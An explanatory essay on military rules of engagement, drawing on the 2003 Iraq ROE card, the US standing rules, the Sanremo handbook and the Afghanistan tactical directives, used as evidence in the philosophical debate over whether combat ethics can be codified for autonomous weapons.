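# Rules of engagement as evidence on whether combat ethics can be codified

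## What rules of engagement are

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military or political authority that set out when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Most countries' forces have them in some form, from secret volumes at headquarters to laminated cards in soldiers' pockets. Some philosophers hold that no set of rules can replace moral judgment, and conclude that a programmed machine cannot exercise it. If they are right, that counts against all autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. ROE bear on this dispute because armies have governed killing with written rules for long enough to leave a record of how such rules work.

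### A card from Iraq

Every US soldier and Marine in Iraq in 2003 received a laminated card of rules of engagement from the American-led land command. The card was dated 31 January, about seven weeks before the invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reprints its full text, which takes a minute or two to read.

The card opens with the words "On order", meaning that enemy military and paramilitary forces count as hostile and may be attacked only once a commander gives the order. After that, a soldier may shoot an Iraqi soldier because he belongs to those forces, without waiting for him to raise his rifle.

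The lines underneath narrow that permission. Before firing, the soldier needs positive identification, which the card defines as "a reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one. A soldier who lacks it must contact the next higher commander, who decides. Soldiers may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. Civilians, hospitals, mosques and historical sites are off limits except in self-defence. Populated areas are also off limits except in self-defence or where the enemy is using them for military purposes. Soldiers may target roads, dams, pipelines and telephone networks only in self-defence or on a commander's order, and even then they should try to disable rather than destroy them.

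Under the card, a soldier may also use deadly force to defend himself, his unit, friendly forces, enemy prisoners, civilians facing a crime such as murder or rape, and people the command has designated, such as Red Cross staff. Soldiers must treat civilians with respect and dignity, but must detain those who interfere with the mission. They may take a civilian's vehicle only with permission from a company-level commander, and must leave a receipt. They must not loot, and they must report violations of the law of war. All these rules apply until the commander orders a switch to a different set for the period after the fighting.

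Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A *rule* fixes in advance what is allowed. Under "no fire within 500 metres" of a hospital, for example, a soldier only has to measure a distance. A *standard*, such as "reasonable force", leaves that decision to whoever applies it. The card's receipt requirement is a rule. Its instructions on respect and dignity are standards, and so is the instruction to minimise collateral damage, the military term for unintended harm to civilians and their property. Much of the card mixes the two, with a flat prohibition followed by an exception that takes judgement to apply. Of the card's bans on attacking particular people or things, only the one protecting people who have surrendered or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness has no exception, and even that one requires someone to judge whether a person is surrendering.

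### How they differ from law and from tactical orders

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), the US Army's reference book for its military lawyers, uses the American joint definition of rules of engagement (ROE) as directives from competent military authority on the circumstances and limits under which US forces start or continue combat with forces they encounter. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a guide for any country's forces, define ROE more broadly to include rules on where forces may go, what posture they may adopt, and whether they may use certain capabilities. They add that ROE are binding commands in some countries and only guidance in others.

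The law of armed conflict, which is separate from rules of engagement (ROE), is the international law that governs conduct in war. It binds states and individuals regardless of their orders. Gary Solis notes in his textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* that the Geneva Conventions never mention ROE and that no treaty deals with them. ROE may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but not more permissive. The analyst Andrew Exum told The Washington Times (2008) that the US rules for Iraq went beyond what international law required. A soldier can therefore break his ROE without committing a war crime. Solis writes that American prosecutors charge such a breach as violation of a lawful general order.

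Criminal law applies separately from the rules of engagement. Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, describes the case of Michael Behenna, a US Army lieutenant in Iraq. Behenna was supposed to take a detainee back to the place of his capture and release him for lack of evidence. Instead he drove the man into the desert, stripped him, pointed a pistol at him, and shot him dead during an unauthorised interrogation. At his court-martial in 2009 he claimed self-defence, saying that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. The panel convicted him, and the highest US military court upheld the conviction, holding that he had lost any right of self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with deadly force. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, objecting that the courts had judged a soldier in a combat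 zone like a man in a barroom brawl. Corn, an Army lawyer, thinks the officers misunderstood the law, and he partly blames the way the American rules describe self-defence.

ROE are also distinct from a commander's tactical orders, which tell a unit what to do and how, such as to take a hill or stop at a line on the map. The Army's handbook advises drafters to keep tactics, doctrine and weapon-safety procedures out of the ROE, since prescribing tactics there "only serves to limit flexibility". It also advises against restating the law of armed conflict, but much of the 2003 card does so. The distinction between law and policy is clear enough at headquarters, but a soldier needs both on the same card.

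### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the card's targeting lines are based on three legal duties. One is distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose this protection while they do so, which helps explain why the card's ban on targeting civilians has a self-defence exception. Distinction is harder when insurgents wear ordinary clothes, because soldiers have to infer from behaviour who is fighting instead of looking for a uniform.

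Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a sniper is firing from an inhabited apartment block, distinction permits an attack on him, but a commander considering levelling the block must weigh the residents' lives against the military advantage. The law gives no formula for this. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of deaths afterwards does not settle whether the attack was proportionate. Self-defence has a separate requirement, also called proportionality, that force not exceed in nature, duration and scope what is needed to stop the threat. Both the American rules and Cole and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

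Precautions in attack are the steps that follow from a duty of constant care to spare civilians, which applies even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. An attacker should verify the target and choose the weapon, time or angle that endangers fewer people. The 2003 card includes two such precautions, the requirement of positive identification and the preference for disabling a bridge over destroying it. A soldier can nearly always look a little longer before firing, and the phrase "constant care" does not specify how long is enough.

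### From political guidance to the card

The rules on a soldier's card have usually passed through several headquarters. In the United States they start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The standing rules apply by default to US operations abroad, and the June 2005 edition was still current when the Army compiled its 2020 handbook. They set out the right of self-defence and list numbered "supplemental measures" that commanders use to adapt the rules to a particular mission.

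The copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act contains sample messages that show how policy is turned into rules. In one, two invented countries, Purple and Yellow, are fighting over their border. Both are American allies, so national policy is complete neutrality. The regional commander applies that policy by filling in the distance in a numbered measure, which then requires US forces to stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts. A navigator can check that distance on a chart. Later the fighting dies down, and a third country, Orange, looks ready to restart it. A new message lifts the 50-mile limit and orders US forces to keep Orange's forces in sight and discourage them by all means short of armed force, which is much harder to check than a distance.

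Commanders can also send requests up the chain of command. In another sample, a task force commander concerned about crime in his area asks for measure 110, the authority to use riot control agents such as pepper spray, and gives his reasons. Any commander who finds the existing rules unclear, too restrictive or unsuited to the mission may make such a request, though intermediate headquarters can reject it. The Army's handbook advises lawyers to explain, for instance, that the unit has a mission earlier planners could not have foreseen. The drafters evidently expect that their rules will not cover every situation, and when they don't, a commander can ask someone with the authority to write a new one.

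Each level of command may tighten the rules it receives from above. The handbook gives the example of unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery or mortar fire at a target that nobody on the firing side can see. If the regional commander's rules leave such fire unrestricted but the task force commander below him wants to limit it, the task force commander adds the appropriate measure to his own ROE message and sends that to his units. He must also notify the Secretary of Defense, because he has made approved rules more restrictive.

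Rules of engagement are issued as an annex to the operation order, the document that gives a force its mission. A leaked example from about 2005, *Annex E (Consolidated ROE) to 3-187 FRAGO 02, OPORD 02-005*, governed the coalition division in Baghdad. It lists 39 references, more than two dozen of which are fragmentary orders, the short orders a headquarters uses to amend a longer one. Several amend earlier amendments. Someone then has to condense the annex into a card for soldiers. The Army's handbook recommends short sentences, common words and one idea per sentence, but acknowledges that nobody in a crisis will stop to read the card. Soldiers rely instead on what they remember from training.

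Outsiders can see only some of these layers. In the American standing rules, the general section on self-defence and the account of how staffs develop ROE are public. The sections on operations at sea, in the air, on land and in space are marked secret or confidential, and they have large gaps in the released copy. Nearly all the numbered measures are blank. A measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but the two together are confidential. ROE for real operations generally have the same classification as the operation plan, while cards are normally unclassified. This skews the public evidence, because the open parts contain mainly principles and definitions. The withheld measures probably contain most of the distances, weapon types and named places, which are closest to rules in the strict sense.

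### The Sanremo menu

The Sanremo Handbook exists partly because of this secrecy. Its editor, Dennis Mandsager of the US Naval War College, explains in the preface that officers came to international courses either knowing little about ROE or knowing a classified national set they could not discuss. He and colleagues from Britain, Canada and Australia spent three years drafting an unclassified version that any country could use. The November 2009 edition is still in use. In the course schedule *2024 Provisional Program ROE* (2024), the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which published the handbook, asks participants to read it beforehand. The Naval War College has since published a similar guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

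The core of the Sanremo volume is a menu of numbered measures. Series 10 to 13 deal with self-defence, series 23 with warning shots, series 31 with identifying targets, series 80 with land mines, series 121 with riot control agents, and series 140 with interference with satellites. Planners pick the measures they need and fill in the blanks marked "SPECIFY" with details such as a range, a weapon, a nationality or a kind of conduct. They can also require a named level of command to approve a measure before it takes effect. Spare numbers leave room for new rules. Many of the options contradict one another, as Mandsager acknowledges, because countries differ in their treaties, their domestic law and their views of what a commander may decide. The menu gives planners a common format for writing rules but leaves the choice of rules to them.

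Whether a measure permits or forbids an action depends on the default. Cole and colleagues call their approach "restrictive", meaning that commanders must assume they have no authority beyond self-defence for any action the ROE do not mention. The American standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or it belongs to a class that needs higher approval. Measures controlled by the President, the Secretary of Defense or the regional commanders therefore mostly permit actions, while those left to lower commanders restrict them. The same American document reverses the default for most operations inside the United States, where weapons and tactics that the rules do not approve need the Secretary's permission.

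The choice of default matters for codification because no list covers every case. A restrictive scheme forbids any action that is not listed, a rule that could be applied mechanically. Under a permissive scheme, the commander may take an unlisted action if it is lawful, so he must weigh proportionality and precautions himself. The American rules acknowledge that ROE "can never substitute for" commanders' "sound judgment".

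### What a person does and what a person is

ROE allow forces to open fire on two different grounds. One is self-defence, which depends on how the other side behaves. American forces may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against them or people they protect, or to demonstrated hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. The meaning of "imminent" has long been disputed, and the only guidance in the American text is that it need not mean immediate. When time and circumstances permit, forces should give a warning and a chance to withdraw, and they may keep using force only while the threat continues. Cole and colleagues are somewhat stricter, allowing force only when peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or look insufficient.

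American rules of engagement explicitly protect self-defense. The 800th Military Police Brigade's version of the Iraq rules opened with a statement, in capitals, that nothing below it limited a soldier's authority and obligation to defend himself and his unit. The standing rules are slightly less absolute, because a unit commander always keeps the right to defend the unit but may restrict how its individual members defend themselves, for example by ordering them to hold fire.

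The other ground for engagement is status. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status", in the words of the Army's handbook. American troops may then attack members of that force on sight, even if they observe no threat, provided they have identified them and the members are not surrendering or out of the fight.

The Baghdad annex shows how much a soldier's authority to shoot depends on the declaration. It lists the Mahdi Army, the militia of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, as a declared hostile force but suspends that status, so troops may engage its members only in self-defence. The Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group based in Iraq, also stays on the list, but a ceasefire agreement gives its members the same protection in practice. A militiaman standing on a corner with a rifle could therefore be a lawful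 target one month and someone troops could shoot only in self-defence the next, without changing his behaviour. Under a status rule, the soldier has the comparatively simple task of judging whether the man is a member and whether the declaration is in force. Someone far above him has already decided, often for political reasons, whether members should die.

In practice, the two grounds overlap. Corn argues that in Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies wore no uniform, the pressures of counterinsurgency stretched self-defence to cover offensive targeting. He attributes part of the problem to the standing rules, which apply to individual soldiers a concept of self-defence that their drafters developed for nations and for warships in the Cold War. If he is right, the rules did not separate the two categories that everything else in them depends on, and soldiers in the field had to work out which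 one applied.

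## The argument that moral judgment in combat cannot be written as rules

Better drafting might have helped the soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who had to work out for themselves which ground for opening fire applied. Some philosophers think there is a limit to what drafting can do. On their view, no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, reproduces sound moral judgment. This is the anti-codifiability thesis, and it underlies an objection to autonomous weapons by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted an objection that did not depend on poor sensors or clumsy software, since engineers may fix those. In outline it runs:

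1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

To reach a conclusion about weapons, they add a requirement from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight. The requirement is that whoever decides to kill in war must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They do not call for an absolute ban. They think a machine's lack of judgment always counts against using it to kill, but that a large enough improvement on human soldiers could outweigh this.

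They leave open what people have that machines lack. It might be conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit each other. Whatever it is, they believe that no programmed machine could have it and that, if they are right, their claims "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

### McDowell on kindness and codes

The best-known defence of the thesis is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). In his example, a kind person attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes the right action will upset one person because another has a right to it. To be reliably kind, then, someone must notice rights as well as feelings, and there is no limit to what else might matter in the same situation. McDowell concludes that virtue resembles perception, because it is an ability to see what a situation requires. He argues that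 if a thoughtful person tried to write that ability down as a code, following the code to the letter would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong to him, even though he had not changed his mind about anything.

McDowell thinks the rules cannot be repaired by ranking the competing concerns in advance, because what matters most depends on the case. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend has seen that the friend's trouble is the important fact that evening. A soldier at a checkpoint, facing a car that does not slow down, may know how fast it is going, that there are children in the back, and that a car bomb killed someone there last week. On McDowell's account, judging well means seeing which of those facts should decide the matter, and the soldier cannot get that from a ranking written at headquarters.

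McDowell thinks people resist this idea because they assume that acting consistently means following a formula. He answers with Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2. The man writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing he is going on as before. The numbers he wrote up to 1000 fit his understanding of the instruction as well as ours. Other people avoid his mistake because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no formula in their heads guarantees it. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, the lack of a formula does not count against moral judgment.

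This removes an objection to the anti-codifiability thesis but does not prove the thesis. McDowell supports it mainly by claiming that a complete moral code would look implausible to an unprejudiced reader. The arithmetic example is also hard to use against machines, since calculators add 2 correctly. A follower of McDowell could answer that a calculator produces results that match the rule but does not follow it. But an army might be satisfied with a weapon whose behaviour matched the rules.

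*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies Wittgenstein to machines, arguing that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so making a rule more precise never removes the need to interpret it. That may be true of every rule, but a ban on firing within 500 metres of a hospital leaves much less to interpret than an instruction to treat civilians with dignity.

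### Dancy on reasons

Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion from the view that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Pleasure is usually a reason for doing something, but in one of Dancy's examples a boy squashes worms for fun, and his pleasure counts against doing it. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. If it is true, a principle that gives a fact the same weight in every case will be wrong in some of them.

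*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) sets out a good reply from defenders of moral principles. Context may change a fact's moral significance, but perhaps only in a finite number of regular ways. If so, a rule with enough exceptions would capture the changes. Drafters of rules of engagement routinely write such exceptions, as they did for the Iraq card's ban on attacking populated areas.

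Dancy answers that even if such principles existed, they would be "cosmic accidents" and hardly what moral philosophy should be looking for. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that Dancy's side undermines its own vocabulary, because it is hard to say what "counting in favour" of an action means if nobody could state in finite terms how reasons combine into a verdict. The dispute remains open, so the objection to autonomous weapons rests on a premise that many moral philosophers reject.

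### Good rules still need judgment

Purves and colleagues also draw on a weaker claim, that applying moral rules takes judgment, which would support much of the same conclusion. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Human Morality* (1992) that even if moral theory did yield a decision procedure, nobody could use it without moral sensitivity, perception, imagination and judgment. Brad Hooker made a similar point in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). As a rule-consequentialist, he judges acts by whether they fit the set of rules with the best consequences, so he has reason to favor rules. Yet he accepts that deciding whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation as well as attention to detail.

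Almost everyone in the debate accepts that applying a moral principle takes moral judgment. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that critics of moral principles keep presenting this point as their own discovery, when their opponents never denied it. It is still a serious difficulty for a weapon designer, because if it is true, loading principles into a machine will not supply the judgment needed to apply them.

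Hooker, though, claims only that applying a rule *can* require judgment, so some rules may need hardly any. A navigator told to stay 50 nautical miles off a coast, for example, needs little more than a chart and a position. Unlike McDowell's stronger claim, Hooker's gives a reason to examine actual rules and see how many are like the navigator's and how many are like "reasonable force".

### The argument from military practice

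Armies seem to be a counterexample to this argument. They write rules for killing beforehand, when there is time to think and lawyers can check the wording, rather than rely on each soldier's moral perception, because frightened and exhausted people judge badly. They train soldiers to follow the rules and punish those who break them. If a soldier identifies his target with reasonable certainty, breaks none of the prohibitions on his rules-of-engagement card and fires, his superiors will normally call that good conduct, whether or not he thought about the ethics. By that standard, a machine that kept the same rules just as reliably would behave just as well, and anyone who demands more of it has to explain why armies do not demand the same of soldiers.

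To resist this argument, someone who thinks moral judgment cannot be written as rules must hold either that armies are wrong about what good conduct in combat is, or that soldiers who seem only to follow rules are also using moral judgment.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might obey the law of armed conflict more consistently than soldiers do, and he designed software to hold them to it. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2022) reports that he cited a US Army mental health survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom had a permissive attitude towards abuse and torture. Arkin reasoned that robots would not be angry or afraid, and that they could have better sensors and more cautious settings. They would only have to be better than the soldiers, not perfect. His argument is about breaking the law less often, and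 it does not depend on the idea that obedience is all there is to good conduct.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that taking the rule of law seriously means automating as much of the law as possible, because human officials are biased and get tired. He describes officials who decide refugee claims from a checklist as already being slow parts in a machine that policymakers designed. In his view, nobody has to master all of morality, because armies and legal systems divide the work. A private's responsibilities differ from a corporal's, and a robot would need only the competence its own post requires.

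MacIntosh also imagines a program called WebGeneral. Platoon leaders would report the risk to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target, and the program would then authorise or refuse the mission. He thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because computers at the time found it harder to recognise objects in the field than to apply rules to a description.

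MacIntosh distinguishes a *rote* conception of law, the literal application of clear rules, from a *deliberation* conception, in which people argue about what unclear rules mean and when they apply. Automation suits the rote conception better, but he thinks it could work on either. A machine might choose at random among the readings lawyers offered, then search past cases for an argument supporting its choice. He thinks the verdict could look respectable, because "good enough is all that law ever is".

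However, MacIntosh does not equate obedience with good conduct. He considers both rules of engagement and professional codes to be rules of thumb, which usually lead to defensible actions but do not cover all of a person's moral duties. He adds that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that there is always a further law for deciding when.

His examples are also weak, because people make the hard judgments and the program combines them. In one, a machine judge adjusts sentences to the offender's remorse, but only after a human interviewer has rated the remorse from one to ten. WebGeneral likewise needs someone to tell it how important the target is.

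### Three claims about codification

Someone could cite military practice as evidence for three different claims: that ethics has principles without exceptions, that rules can guide an agent who lacks moral judgment, and that rules can give acceptable results in a narrow domain. These claims should be assessed separately because evidence for one may give no support to another.

Military practice gives almost no support to the claim that ethics has exceptionless principles. Rules of engagement are full of exceptions, and headquarters amend them constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from guides that help people decide what to do. In its stock market analogy, "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice, whereas an investor can follow advice to keep a diversified portfolio. Rules of engagement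 are guides, so they could work well even if Dancy were right that no true moral principles underlie them.

It is harder to tell from the military record whether rules can guide an agent who has no moral judgment, because almost everyone who has carried a rules-of-engagement card was an adult with a moral upbringing. When such people apply the rules sensibly, it is hard to know how much was due to the rules and how much to their own judgment. The best evidence would come from rules that require only taking a measurement or checking a list, and from procedures that people carry out more or less mechanically.

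Judgment may also be exercised elsewhere in the organisation. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) quotes the military ethicist George Lucas, for whom morality and legality belong to "the system as a whole", of which the machine is one component. On that view, the weapon may need no judgment of its own if the people who set its task and limits have used theirs. Purves and colleagues would still object, comparing an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who does what the rules require but cannot appreciate the moral reasons for it. They concede that armies sometimes enlist such people by accident, but regard a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight as morally different.

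The remaining claim, about acceptable results, is the most modest and the most relevant to anyone buying weapons. It is compatible with everything McDowell and Dancy wrote, since a machine might do what good judgment requires without exercising any. The legal scholar John Danaher, who discusses the argument on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, imagines a soldier of sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene. A machine with no moral judgment picks a wrong one 5 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but only someone who cared a great deal about acting for the right reasons would prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions. They reply that a machine would still not be acting for the right reasons, which is a separate objection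 from the one about codes.

Perfection is the wrong standard. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) analyses the computation needed to predict consequences, apply general rules and perform similar tasks, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. It recommends that designers aim for the best possible result with limited time, memory and knowledge.

### Machines that learn from cases

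Danaher thinks the argument by Purves and colleagues is weakest in its premise that a machine needs codified morality, which they spend little time on. The premise fits a machine whose programmers write out the principles it follows. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure for finding patterns and supply many sample cases, and the machine develops its own way of sorting them. MacIntosh likewise suggests that a robot might learn by copying people's moral reactions, even if nobody could describe what those people were doing. Current language models also learn largely from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an early attempt to teach a machine morality, which outputs short verdicts on descriptions of everyday situations. Its verdict on driving on a flat tyre, for instance, is "bad".

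McDowell's account of moral education is a little like this. Pupils see what to do in a few instances, hear some talk about why, and go on to handle new cases without anyone stating a universal principle. He adds that this works only if people share a common human nature and forms of life. A machine doesn't share these, although the human judgments it trains on carry traces of them.

A defender of the argument might reply that a trained network is still a program, so if it judged well, morality would turn out to be codifiable as an enormous set of numbers. A machine does need morality to be codifiable in that broad sense, but McDowell and Dancy give no reason to think it isn't, because they were writing about principles that a person could state and apply. Both sides of their debate generally accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect, which implies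 that some pattern, however long and untidy, links the facts to the verdicts. Critics of principles deny only that this pattern counts as a principle, since it would be too sprawling to explain anything, but a weapon would not need it to explain anything. Whether a machine could learn the pattern from a manageable number of cases is an open question, and partly an experimental one, so the argument cannot show, as its proponents hoped, that machine judgment is impossible in principle.

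*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) tries to close this gap with a result from computer science. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish running. The paper infers that nobody can guarantee that a machine which has learned its moral principles will always reach a decision, and that the machine is therefore not a moral agent. This standard is oddly strict, because nobody can give that guarantee about a soldier either. An engineer could also give the program a time limit, after which the weapon holds its fire.

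### Schieman's three obstacles

Practical difficulties remain even if no argument shows that the task is impossible. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, assumes that an acceptable autonomous weapon must at least be able to follow the law, and he identifies three obstacles to building one.

The *heterogeneity problem* is that laws contain very different kinds of rules. A rule can be as specific as a computer instruction to write 0 and move the tape right if the current value is 1, or as general as the rule that one should always treat people with respect, which applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or merely permit it. The Iraq card covered much of this range, from a rule about vehicle receipts to one about respecting civilians.

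The *semantic problem* is that laws use ordinary words whose meaning shifts between communities and contexts. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman has the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people. He would allow self-defence, but when he tries to add that exception he ends up with "unless it is strictly necessary", which is just as vague.

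The *global reasoning problem* is that rules rarely apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers take this as a ban on assassination, as the US Army's 1956 field manual did, but a reader could not guess that from the text. Rules can also conflict. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry a recognised emblem. In counter-insurgency campaigns, Schieman writes, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving wounded people life-saving care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. To reconcile this permission with the Convention's purpose, a soldier or a machine would have to know a good deal about the campaign as well as the two texts.

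Schieman does not think these obstacles are insurmountable, and he suspects they also help explain why soldiers break the law. He is partly sympathetic to the idea that a machine could learn lawful behaviour from data without representing any laws, but he worries that it would learn only an approximation of the rule. It might, for example, treat the ban on targeting civilians as holding only when other things are equal, and nobody could inspect it to find out. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the law makes an exception for civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and a machine that learned the ban without that exception would have learned the wrong rule. He also thought that learning systems coped badly with situations unlike their training data, though he accepted that larger ones might improve unexpectedly fast.

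### Four questions for the evidence

The three obstacles do not affect all rules equally. A no-fire distance avoids most of them, while proportionality is subject to all three. What military practice shows about codification therefore depends on the details of particular rules and how people use them. Four questions help identify these details.

1. *Do the rules settle cases without moral judgment?* If a clerk with a map and a list could apply a rule correctly, so perhaps could a machine. If the rule contains a word like "reasonable", someone still has to decide what it requires.
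2. *Do people follow them?* If soldiers forget their cards or ignore them, an army's good conduct is no evidence that its rules work, and its crimes are no evidence that they fail.
3. *Is the result acceptable when people follow them?* Troops might obey every line and still kill people they should have spared, or fail to protect people they could have saved.
4. *Is their content moral or merely policy?* The 50-mile limit off the coasts of Purple and Yellow was easy to apply, but it served a policy of neutrality. A ship's computer could keep to the limit perfectly without showing that anyone had codified ethics.

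## Whose purposes the rules serve: law, politics and military need

Whether a rule is moral or merely policy depends largely on why someone wrote it. Daniel Maurer, a law professor who served in Iraq as an engineer in 2003 and as an Army lawyer in 2010, says in WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) that rules of engagement come from national policy, the unit's mission and the law of armed conflict. Policy and mission may loosen or tighten the rules, but a rule that breaks the law is an unlawful order.

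The 2003 Iraq card's ban on shooting people who have surrendered comes from the law, and no government could lawfully have left it out. The Baghdad division's protection for the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, the Iranian group with a ceasefire agreement, came from policy. Rules made for military reasons can also protect people. In 2010 General David Petraeus, commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered every patrol to go out with an Afghan unit, partly because foreign troops who misunderstood local customs sometimes harmed civilians, according to the text reprinted in CENTCOM's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010).

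### Where the rules and morality part

Some rules forbid things that morality would probably allow. Petraeus's order also barred commanders from using "fires" (bombs, shells and rockets) when they could not assess the risk that civilians were present, with two secret exceptions concerning danger to coalition and Afghan troops. Suppose a bomb-maker is in a farmhouse, and the commander thinks the family has left but cannot check. The law would let him weigh a small risk to the family against the people the bomb-maker's bombs will kill, and many would think a strike justified, but the order forbids it. The order may still be sensible, because commanders who are free to weigh such risks will sometimes do it badly.

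Other rules allow things that many people find wrong. In March 2026, five days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. The ship was returning from a naval exercise in India, where the participating ships were unarmed. Eighty-seven sailors died and 61 were missing. Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, told WBUR that the attack was lawful because in wartime a navy may sink an enemy warship almost anywhere outside neutral waters, without warning and whether or not it is armed. He was less sure that the submarine's crew had met their duty to help survivors. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill sailors who pose no threat will find these rules too loose. But the rules permitted the attack without requiring it, so whoever ordered it still had to decide whether it was right.

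Many rules are morally neutral in themselves. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes rules of engagement as a control system that ties decisions about force to strategy, law and the management of escalation. A government that wants to keep a border clash small may forbid its aircraft to cross the border, even in pursuit of a lawful target. Armies also draw lines between neighbouring units to keep them from shelling each other. Both units need to know where the line is, but it would usually work just as well along the next road.

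### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In January 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had a new tactical directive, a commander's guidance on using force that supplements the rules of engagement. NATO's spokesman presented it in moral terms, calling respect for each Afghan life "a human imperative" (NATO, 2009). In May, US aircraft bombed the village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), American investigators found the strikes lawful but recommended that troops who faced no direct or imminent threat give priority to avoiding civilian casualties.

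General Stanley McChrystal took command in June and issued a stricter directive on 1 July. He told commanders to limit air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* explains that if Taliban fighters took cover in a residential compound, troops could break contact and wait instead of bombing it. Afghan forces would search houses. Troops kept their right of self-defence.

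McChrystal's main argument was that bombing villages would lose the war. Each strike might win a skirmish but turn Afghans against the coalition, which needed their support to succeed. The extract in ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* acknowledges "a legal and a moral issue" but calls the issue above all operational. New Politics' *Afghan Rules of Engagement* (2009), a commentary published before the plan's release, concluded that military advantage, not morality, had driven the change. It also pointed out that troops in danger could still use massive force near civilians, so the policy continued to put soldiers' lives first.

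Critics at home thought it did the opposite. The commentator Ralph Peters asked on Fox News whether anyone could win a war "without killing the enemy". Media Matters' *Peters distorts directive on rules of engagement* (2010) replied that the directive told troops to fight the insurgents. A more serious worry was that soldiers under fire would go without air support. McChrystal had conceded that restraint carried risks for his troops, and by 2010 officials were concerned that some units were avoiding air strikes even when appropriate, according to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*. The directive did not require that much caution. When Petraeus replaced it in August 2010, he kept the emphasis on civilians but forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. He called it "a moral imperative" to protect both Afghan civilians and the troops.

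Petraeus said that the coalition was causing fewer civilian casualties, and United Nations figures support him. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, an impressive fall given that the coalition was growing and fighting more. These figures do not isolate the effect of McChrystal's directive, which came halfway through 2009 and followed the January directive. Civilian deaths overall rose because insurgents killed more people. More coalition troops died too, but because there were more of them and they were fighting more, the totals cannot show whether the restrictions were responsible.

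Even if the rules led to some soldiers' deaths, they were not necessarily too strict. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state must accept greater risks to its own forces to limit harm to civilians. On his view, the directive required only what soldiers were already obliged to do. But nobody could work out from that principle how long a platoon should wait outside a compound, and Petraeus did not claim that his text could settle such questions. He wrote that commanders "cannot anticipate every engagement" and told troops that his intent mattered more than the letter.

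### American policy in 2025 and 2026
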